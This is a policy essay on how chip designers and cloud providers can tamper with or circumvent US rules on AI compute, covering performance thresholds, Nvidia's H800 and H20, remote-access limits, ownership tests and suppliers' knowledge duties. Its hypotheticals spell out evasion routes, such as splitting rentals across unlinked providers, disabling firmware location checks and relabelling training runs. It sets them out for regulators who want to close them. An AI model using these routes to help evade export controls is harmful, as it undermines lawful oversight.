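# Protecting AI compute regulations from tampering by the companies that supply the compute

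## What compute rules require and how a supplier can defeat them

Compute is the processing power that AI developers use to train and run their models. Most of it comes from accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers of the largest models link thousands or tens of thousands of these chips into clusters, which sit in data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling. The United States and other governments now regulate AI partly through this hardware, and they leave much of the work to the companies that make it and rent it out. Those companies also write the chips' low-level software, hold the records and choose the customers, so they can weaken rules that cost them money, sometimes without breaking them.

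### Who supplies compute

Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD have contract manufacturers make their accelerators. Server makers such as Supermicro build the chips into machines. A few very large cloud and internet companies, called hyperscalers, own most of these machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

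Neoclouds, which are younger companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, also supply compute. Verdict, a business news site, names CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Crusoe as the main ones and notes that Nvidia both sells to neoclouds and invests in them. Some AI companies run data centres for their own use, as Meta largely does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts these as compute providers too, because otherwise a company could escape a rule about customers by declaring that it has none.

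One firm can play several of these parts. Google designs AI chips, operates data centres, develops AI and rents compute to other AI developers. It held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google divides that compute between its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers.

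### Why governments regulate the hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through compute. A government can keep chips from someone because they are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Compute also comes in countable units, and a few companies dominate several steps of its production. These properties let a government see who is building what, steer resources towards some developers, and stop others.

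The same authors warn that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that some dangerous specialised models need little of it. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on governing AI models in use, cites Alexander's stronger objection that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. That seems right for the use of small and medium models, but it applies less to training the largest ones, which still takes clusters that few companies own.

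An inspector can count the chips in a warehouse, but it is harder to verify how much computing a cluster did in a past month, and for whom, because the provider usually owns the only system that measures usage.

### What the rules ask of suppliers

The oldest kind of rule forbids sales or leases to certain parties. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued guidance on this kind of rule. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt's (2026) summary, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. BIS (2026) added that genuine data-centre operators did not, for the time being, have to stop using chips they already had.

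Other rules make the supplier find out who its customers are. Under the licensing policy for China and Macau that BIS adopted in January 2026, the company receiving the chips must vet its own customers and users, including those who would only use the chips over a network. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS wrote the policy with cloud companies in mind.

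Reporting duties go further because the supplier must submit the information. The US rule on remote access, which took effect in November 2026, includes such a duty. Exporters who rely on its exemption for US-owned customers in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, must file monthly reports on the parties, product, quantity and destination, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, imposed a broader duty. It required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with fast enough internal networking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the duty.

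Record-keeping rules leave the information with the supplier until an official asks for it. BIS's *Part 762* requires exporters to keep contracts, correspondence, accounts and other papers for five years. An exporter may replace originals with copies only if its system logs every change, who made it, and when, and nobody can alter that log afterwards.

In the United States, a duty to build a security function into the product is still only proposed in a bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The act is meant to reveal whether exported chips have been smuggled. Its demands may turn out to be modest. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would accept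 software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure as the "chip security mechanism", and periodic audits at the customer's site would count.

Apart from the outright bans, nearly all of this turns on what the supplier writes down, or on what it builds.

### Compute providers as the regulator's helpers

Governments have long used private companies this way. Banks must establish who their customers are and act against illicit payments, and airlines must check identities and refuse some passengers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles in which compute providers would do the same for the most advanced AI.

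As a *securer*, the provider protects a developer's model and data against theft. As a *record keeper*, it stores basic facts about who used how much compute. As a *verifier*, it checks what customers tell it. For example, if a developer says that it trained several small models, none big enough to report, the provider compares the claim with how the chips were running. As an *enforcer*, it cuts off or slows down a customer who breaks the rules, or refuses to start a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

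Heim and colleagues assessed what a willing provider could do, and judged much of this possible with tools that providers already had. They rated record keeping and closing accounts "highly feasible", and thought that providers could probably tell large-scale training from other work. Providers could not check which data or code went into a model without looking at the customer's files. Heim and colleagues offered all this as a concept to debate, not a finished policy.

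Section 4.2 of the paper considers the unwilling provider. Providers are intermediaries, but they also set prices, choose customers and make their own deals, so Heim and colleagues argue that someone must regulate them too. They say this need grows once providers start screening AI developers on the state's behalf. They suggest spot checks, a registry of chip sales, and perhaps licences like those held by operators of other critical infrastructure. They write that it will be key that government rules are "upheld and not tampered with".

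They worry most about cases where the provider and the AI developer are one company, as with Google, or close partners, as with Microsoft and OpenAI. Both sides profit from fast progress, which creates "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Here they want more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and rules that keep providers independent of their customers, with antitrust law as a possible backstop. They do not say what tampering would consist of, so work on preventing it has to start by defining it.

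### Tampering and circumvention

A supplier can defeat a compute rule by tampering or circumvention. It *tampers* when it changes a device, program or record so that the rule no longer works as the government set it, for example by deleting a customer's hours from its log. It *circumvents* the rule when it arranges its products, customers or contracts so that the rule does not apply, for example by dividing a customer's contract between two subsidiaries so that each stays below a reporting limit.

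Chip rentals in Southeast Asia are the best-known real case of possible circumvention. From October 2023, US rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that it was unclear from the text whether renting out computing time counted, that data centres went up in neighbouring countries, and that Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared free to rent them. BIS had given that reading some support. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had once advised that providing computational capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user.

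BIS now describes its November rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also maintains that the 2023 text already covered renting from such data centres, a claim that National Law Review openly disbelieves. If BIS is right, the rentals were plain violations, so whether conduct counts as circumvention or violation can depend on how a regulator interprets its own rule three years later.

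The distinction matters because the two problems need largely different remedies. An unalterable log would accurately record a contract written to stay under the limit, but wouldn't prevent it. Better-drafted rules could address such contracts, but not a forged log.

### Where a supplier can defeat a rule

There are six points at which a supplier can do one or the other. The cases below are hypothetical.

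- Product design. A rule covers chips above a certain speed. The designer brings out a chip just below it, and customers buy twice as many.
- The choice and description of customers. A provider may not lease to companies with a Chinese parent. A firm founded last month asks for 5,000 accelerators, and the sales team enters it as a local cloud business without asking who owns it.
- Records. Providers must report every training run above a threshold. Before the report is due, an engineer relabels one long run as forty unrelated jobs.
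- Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Chips must check their location and stop working in forbidden countries. The designer sends one good customer an update in which the check always passes.
- Physical custody. Inspectors are coming on Tuesday to count the servers in a data centre. On Monday night a lorry takes 300 of them somewhere else.
- Influence on the regulator. The agency has no engineers who can write a compliance test, so it borrows some from the largest chip designer. Every product that the designer sells passes.

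The last of these need not involve tampering or circumvention, since a supplier with enough influence can have the rule changed, often lawfully. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence package. The bill would have given US buyers priority access to AI chips.

How a supplier can tamper depends on what it controls. The chip designer mostly controls product design and firmware, while the compute provider holds the usage records and the machines. To disable a function in an Nvidia chip, a neocloud would have to find a flaw or get Nvidia's help. Google designs TPUs and runs them in its own data centres, so it could disable a function in one without outside help.

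### When the owner is the one to guard against

Engineers distinguish several degrees of protection against tampering. A *tamper-proof* device would be one that nobody can alter, but no sensible engineer promises this against an opponent with enough money and time. A *tamper-evident* device can be altered, but the tampering leaves a trace, such as a broken numbered seal on a server's lid. The seal only helps if somebody inspects it. A *tamper-responsive* device detects tampering and reacts, for example by erasing its cryptographic keys so that it can no longer sign statements a regulator would accept. It needs no inspector on site, but a false alarm may disable an expensive machine.

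Ordinary data-centre security assumes that the owner is honest and the attacker is an outsider. Heim and colleagues list locks, cameras, guards, firewalls and prompt firmware updates among the provider's duties. These work well against a thief but do nothing against the provider, which has the keys, stores the camera footage and installs the updates. The provider's position is closer to that of a householder with an electricity meter, which the utility seals because the householder has a reason to slow it down.

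An owner is also a far stronger attacker than a burglar. It can work for years instead of minutes, it has the manuals, and no guard will interrupt it. A company with 10,000 identical servers can ruin a dozen while learning to open the rest without damage.

In *attestation*, a device cryptographically signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. This can expose a compute provider that has altered the firmware, as long as the provider lacks the designer's signing key. It does not reveal a loophole that the designer itself put into the official firmware, because the signature will still be valid.

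Researchers who study how rival states might check each other's AI projects have had to assume from the start that the owner of the compute may be dishonest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats the data-centre operator as a "Prover" who must convince a "Verifier". The Verifier takes time-stamped digital fingerprints of all traffic on the cable between the data centre and the outside world, and the operator must later show that the work it declared matches them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests cameras to watch the chips and the verification equipment, which only helps if somebody other than the owner controls the cameras. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expects people to keep finding flaws in early verification hardware, so it supplements the hardware with inspections, rewards for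 whistleblowers and ordinary espionage.

A government can check a supplier on its own territory more easily than it can check another state. BIS can demand an exporter's records and go to court if the exporter refuses, and employees can tell investigators what they know. These sources of evidence are most useful when the supplier kept accurate records or when someone saw the records being tampered with.

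## Numerical limits, and the products and leases built to fall outside them

Most US limits on AI chips are numerical, so an official can compare a chip's data sheet with the limit, and a supplier knows before it pays for a new design whether it will be able to sell the chip. But the supplier can also design chips to fall just outside the limit. Nvidia has twice released such chips for China, and since November 2026 data centres abroad have also had a numerical threshold to stay under.

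### How BIS measures a chip

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. AI models run mostly on one repeated step, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Chip makers count that step as two operations, so the formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with the factor of two already included. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832, the figure National Law Review uses. Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a designer gains nothing by quoting the speed in shorter or longer numbers. BIS uses the speed for ordinary, "dense" calculations. Nvidia's brochures often print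 a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero.

TPP leaves out how fast a chip reads its memory and exchanges data with other chips. Developers care about both speeds, and Nvidia took advantage of their omission when it designed its chips for China.

### Chips designed to the limit

The limits of October 2022 covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS now calls TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and ran its links at exactly 600. About a month after the limits were introduced, Nvidia announced the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400. In March 2023 it brought out the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. The H800 scored more than three times the processing limit but needed no licence for export to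 China.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Position under US limits for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025 |

Slow links limit performance most when thousands of chips train one model together, but good engineers can work around them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software written to use the chips' links efficiently.

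In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion and restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Suppliers could have avoided this limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists the thresholds. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the top tier if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters had to notify BIS about before shipping.

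These limits worked well against some designs. To sell a chip with a TPP of 4,000 outside both tiers, a designer would have to spread it over more than 2,500 square millimetres, about three times the area of the largest chip that standard lithography machines can print in one piece. Nvidia avoided the limits another way with the H20, which it began selling in 2024. It cut arithmetic performance to about 15% of an H100's, for a TPP of 2,368, but kept the chip's area at about 814 square millimetres, for a density of 2.9. That put the H20 32 points below the TPP threshold of 2,400 and about 0.3 below the density threshold of 3.2. Nvidia kept the fast links and fitted faster memory than the H100's. When a finished model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or part of a word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and an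 H20 can match or beat an H100 at this work.

All these sales were lawful because the chips Nvidia sold were within the limits BIS had published. On this reading, Nvidia complied and there is nothing more to explain. Regulators publish a number to tell an industry what it may sell, and a supplier that held itself to a stricter, unwritten limit would only lose business to a competitor that did not.

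On the other reading, Nvidia defeated the purpose of the limits. BIS has said that the 2022 and 2023 controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The H800 matched the arithmetic performance of a chip that BIS was trying to keep out of China. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could use it for AI, she would control it the very next day. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 sixteen months after that warning.

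The criticism that these chips defeated the purpose of the limits applies more to the H800 than to the H20, which was a much weaker chip for training. The government also kept changing its position on the H20. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In July they said they would grant licences, and Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, argued that Chinese developers should come to depend on American chips. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

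In December 2025 President Trump said that he would also allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has faster memory, in return for a 25% share of the sales. The following month BIS adopted a licensing policy that lets officials consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. National Law Review puts the TPP of AMD's MI325X at 20,919, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit products already on sale. According to the Federal Register (2026), a supplier may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment first.

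### Renting what a company may not buy

By early 2025 Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He said that Malaysia's recent growth in data centres was about three gigawatts, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

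BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November 2026, sets a numerical limit on such rentals. Its new section 744.24 covers data centres outside the United States that serve restricted companies, meaning those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who sends advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the scores of all the chips concerned. Up to 757 H100s, at 15,832 each, fall within the limit, as do up to three of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each.

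The limit also applies after delivery. Suppose a Japanese provider owns 5,000 H100s and leases 600 of them, totalling 9.5 million TPP, to an AI company in Shanghai. The provider needs no licence under this section. Later, the customer asks for another 200, which would bring the total to 12.7 million. The chips would stay in their racks and keep the same owner, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, so the provider must get a licence before it agrees. It would still need the licence if it supplied the extra 200 chips from its other site and the two sites were "linked data centers", joined by a network so that they share resources and work as one.

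The rule also covers some indirect customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies when an unrestricted customer rents the chips to train a model for a restricted company, or merely supplies such a company with a model. The firm calculates that data centres already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably meant the 12 million limit.

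A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. This requirement has no quantity threshold, which makes it harder to design around. US-owned recipients can be exempt from it but must still comply with section 744.24, which has no exception for American-owned data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain pre-approved entities.

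BIS made an exemption from section 744.24 for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that pick the next video or product for a user. The system must do nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), systems that incorporate generative models do not qualify. The exemption probably spares Chinese retail and social media companies much trouble. But it depends on someone knowing what the chips are doing, and a cluster that ranks videos one day can train a language model the next. A provider cannot check the code without opening the customer's files.

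### How much fits under the limit

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but which was never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new limit is less than half of that, and WilmerHale calls it notably low. It caps capacity rather than the total amount of computing, so a restricted company may use 750 H100s for a day or for three years.

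DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same training would take a little over five months on 750 H100s, so a restricted company could train a model on the scale of V3 within the limit. V3 dates from December 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of it, so the limit probably still slows the most ambitious training.

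A customer could also avoid the limit by renting from several providers, because it applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. If five unconnected companies in five countries each lease 750 H100s to the same Shanghai developer, each company stays under 12 million while the developer has 3,750 chips. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that operators cannot escape the limit by dividing capacity among several sites, but that is true only where the sites are linked.

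Training one model across distant sites means sending large amounts of data over slow connections, which offers some protection. But that protection is weakening. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which each site works alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. The protection also doesn't apply to a developer that wants to run a finished model for its users or try out many small ones, because neither requires connecting the sites.

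If the developer did join the five sites with its own software, BIS could argue that they had become linked. The definition covers sites networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", and National Law Review notes that digital links count as well as physical ones. The providers would answer that the sites do not replicate one another's data and that no provider knew about the other four. US export rules also forbid any action taken with intent to evade them. This ban might apply to the developer, if BIS could prove intent and had some way to punish a company in Shanghai, but it would hardly apply to a provider that leased 750 chips in good faith. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence duties, which may persuade a government to inspect its data centres more closely.

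Lawyers also disagree about the reverse case, in which one provider serves many restricted customers. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would together use 15.8 million TPP. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting what "companies" within the rule receive at a data centre, which suggests combining the customers' totals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the point unresolved. If nobody has to combine the totals, a large company could place its orders through ten small ones.

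National Law Review also points out that section 744.24 does not by its terms apply to a Chinese company that rents chips installed in the United States, because those chips have never left the country.

### Subsidiaries and the suspended Affiliates Rule

A company should not be able to avoid the restrictions through an ordinary subsidiary. If a Shanghai company sets up a wholly owned firm in Singapore, that firm is still restricted because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. A looser arrangement may work. The founders might leave and start an independent company in Singapore, with their old employer as a 30% shareholder, and rent chips for projects that interest the employer. The new firm would then fall outside the restrictions because it has no Chinese parent.

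BIS expected something like this. It wants data centres to check whether persons in restricted countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly, and National Law Review quotes its aim of catching "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". But the licence duty depends on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the duty as if ownership or control were enough, while most of the other firms' summaries use the headquarters test. The independent firm in Singapore would be covered under Jones Day's version but not under the other, unless its work counts as indirect access for the old employer.

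BIS has a more general rule on ownership, but it is not in force. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend the restrictions on companies on US restriction lists, chiefly the Entity List, to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. The Entity List names foreign parties that Americans may not supply without a licence. Listed parties' shares are added together, so listed owners with 30% and 25% would bring a company under the rule. Without the rule, a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and the listing does not automatically cover it.

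BIS (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Dechert expects the rule to return after that date unless BIS acts again (*A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, but Crowell & Moring connects it with the trade truce between the United States and China, in which Washington agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing agreed to suspend its export limits on rare earths (*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

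For advanced chips, the pause matters less because the headquarters test already covers the subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It matters more when the listed company is based elsewhere, such as a third-country trading firm that BIS has listed for smuggling. Even if the rule were in force, such a firm could avoid triggering it by limiting its stake in an affiliate to 49%.

### Whether BIS may regulate computing as a service

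BIS takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. Chips are clearly items, but computing time on a chip that stays where it is may not be. For years BIS thought it wasn't, and said so in advice it issued in January 2009 and confirmed in 2014.

WilmerHale says the November rule appears to expand BIS's authority, and notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote use. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS acted, and the lobbying makes it awkward for the agency to claim it already had that power.

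BIS's best argument is that it still regulates the chip. The act also lets it restrict exports for uses it considers a threat, so its power to attach a condition about remote customers when it licenses a sale looks fairly secure. The regulations have long defined an in-country transfer to include a change in how an item is used, which gives BIS some support for its treatment of later leases as well. Its case for the duty on existing data centres seems weakest. Some of them bought their chips lawfully and have changed nothing since, and WilmerHale could not tell from the rule which prohibition their new licence is supposed to lift.

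BIS's claim that the 2023 text already covered rentals may cost companies more. It applies to data centres where a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the computing, and BIS has urged companies that supplied them without a licence to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and BIS's own record gives the firm some support. In May 2025, BIS published a policy statement on supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS called such supply a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, which seems to fit poorly with the claim that it had already banned it in many cases.

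The courts may take some time to settle this, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's export-control work from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. A judge may first consider the question when a company contests a penalty. Until then, a provider has to decide whether to obey a rule it might be able to defeat in court. Most will probably obey, since they need Nvidia's next chips and BIS can hold those back.

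### Drafting against circumvention

A regulator can make a numerical limit harder to design around by adding things together. Performance density did this for small chips, and the provision on linked data centres does it for neighbouring sites. The next step would be to count everything one customer rents from any provider, which would cover the Shanghai developer with five providers. Someone would have to keep a central register, however, because no provider can see what its customer rents from the other four. The more a rule adds together, the harder it is for a company to tell from its own records whether it is complying. Providers already face this problem when workloads move between sites and several customers share the same machines. A provider that has to count its restricted customers together could need a licence because two of them grew in the same month.

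A purpose test judges a product or contract by what it is for. BIS used one in 2023 for chips that stayed under the limits but went against the rule's original intention, and the exemption for recommender systems is another. Such a test would have covered the H800, but it also leaves honest suppliers unsure whether they comply. An engineer who slows a chip's links to make it cheaper and one who does it to get past BIS produce the same chip, so a regulator needs evidence of intent, such as emails, to tell them apart. Tax authorities have long faced this problem. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax office must consult an independent panel before using it. Such safeguards protect ordinary business but also let through a good deal of clever tax planning.

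BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a certain product or customer. It did so for the A100 and H100 in August 2022, before the general rule came out, and the November rule gives it the same power over data centres. This is the quickest answer to the five-provider problem, if BIS finds out about it. The company that gets the letter bears a sudden cost. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after the notice about the H20, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. Competitors may not know that the letter exists, and because BIS can choose its targets one at a time, it can also leave out companies it favours.

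Regular revision keeps a numerical limit close to its purpose as products change. BIS took a year to deal with the A800 and H800, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up. It can act faster, because the 2018 act lets it skip the usual public comment period, and the November rule was binding two months before comments closed. But chips take years to design, and data-centre leases can run even longer. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, declined to enforce it and then repealed it. It also issued the Affiliates Rule and suspended it twice. After these reversals, a company may reasonably wait for the next version of a rule before spending money on compliance. It can ask BIS for an advisory opinion in the meantime, though cloud companies that relied on the 2009 opinion may not find that reassuring.

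## Legal duties of suppliers, and the test of the Megaspeed case

A supplier has a good reason not to find out who its customer is if doing so would mean losing the sale. US export law tries to remove that reason by treating suppliers, in some cases, as if they knew what they did not find out. The best-documented test of this approach is Nvidia's business with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of diverting the chips to China.

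### What counts as knowing

BIS can punish many violations without proving what anyone knew. If a chip needs a licence for Malaysia and a company ships it without one, BIS can fine the company even for an honest mistake. But rules about customers and uses depend on what the supplier knew. Section 744.24, the November 2026 limit on renting chips to restricted companies, applies only to someone with "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that exceeds the limit.

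The regulations define knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. BIS may infer that awareness if a person disregarded facts he knew or deliberately avoided learning them. Jones Day notes that the November rule uses this definition.

Suppose a sales manager hears from two colleagues that a customer in Singapore resells its servers in Shenzhen. He tells them to stop putting such things in emails and ships the next order. He can't be sure the rumour is true, but he probably has knowledge in the legal sense. His company may have it too, because BIS warns in its guidance that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's.

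BIS also publishes a list of *red flags*, signs that should make an exporter suspicious. For example, the customer may have little background in the business or may decline the installation and maintenance that buyers normally want, or the delivery address may belong to a freight forwarder. In May 2025 BIS added signs specific to AI chips, such as a data centre operator that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run what it has ordered. An exporter who sees a red flag must investigate it, and should ship only if the answers explain it.

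Under these duties, a supplier that checks more closely where its chips are, for instance with the tracking tool that Nvidia now offers, takes on liabilities that a competitor avoids by checking less. A company may not sell, finance or service an item once it knows that someone has exported it illegally. If Nvidia learned that 2,000 of its chips were in Shenzhen, it would probably have to stop repairing them and sending them software updates, and investigators would want to know what it had asked the buyer.

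A government can avoid much of the argument about what a supplier knew by presuming that a chip is controlled unless shown otherwise. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced chips for a Chinese designer called Sophgo that ended up in Huawei's AI accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, put the number of chips in the millions. In January 2025 BIS told contract manufacturers to treat any chip made with an advanced process as a controlled AI chip unless an exemption applied. Under this presumption, a manufacturer can no longer rely only on the customer's description of the chip. BIS put the presumption's status in doubt a few months later, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but Moolenaar wrote that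 manufacturers had generally complied. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to rebut the presumption (National Law Review, 2026).

A presumption like this suits chip factories, which make a limited number of designs and can examine each one. It would be much harder to apply to a data centre, where customers change every week.

### Customer checks under the November rule

The November rule uses a weaker presumption for data centres. BIS expects an exporter to collect information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including those on who owns its customers, and to be able to hand it over. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the rule treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", as quoted in National Law Review. The exporter can still resolve the red flag before shipping.

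Suppose a Taiwanese server maker receives an order for 2,000 H100s from a provider in Chile. It asks who will use them, and the provider replies that its contracts are confidential. A year ago the server maker could have said that confidentiality clauses are normal, and BIS would have needed other evidence that the company was aware of a high probability of restricted use. Under the new rule the refusal is enough evidence, unless the server maker gets an answer another way, perhaps from an auditor who reads the contracts and reports only who owns the customers.

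An exporter who ships chips without a licence must also send the recipient a notice that using them to serve restricted companies above the limit would need BIS's authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. The notice makes it hard for the data centre to claim later that it didn't know the rules. Morrison Foerster points out that the duty to get a licence for a later change of use applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale.

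All this still depends on what the data centre writes down. If it refuses to answer, the exporter is at risk, but a convincing lie protects the exporter, which then has satisfactory answers on file. Although lying would break the law, a small company abroad with no American assets may not worry much about that, and an exporter that wants the sale has little reason to check the answers.

BIS proposed a more direct check in January 2024. US cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who ultimately owned it. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS took comments until April 2024 and does not appear to have finalised the rule. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one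 of them, Executive Order 14110, but the other, which he signed in January 2021, is enough to support the identity checks, so BIS could probably revive them. The checks would not cover a company like Megaspeed, which is foreign and runs its own machines, but the November rule can reach such a company through its American chips.

### Lying to the regulator, and building in a cheat

A supplier that tampers with a device or a record will usually have to lie about it eventually, and several laws punish such lies. The export regulations forbid making false or misleading statements to BIS or concealing material facts. A company must also tell BIS if a material fact changes after it makes a statement. Under general criminal law, a person who knowingly makes a false statement to a federal agency faces up to five years in prison, and one who alters or destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation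 faces up to twenty. At the Megaspeed hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its relevant records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

BIS can set more specific conditions when it licenses a sale, and breaking one is itself a violation. For example, it could require that the designer never send those chips an update that weakens a location check. But these conditions apply only to licensed exports, and most of Nvidia's chips go to American customers who need no licence.

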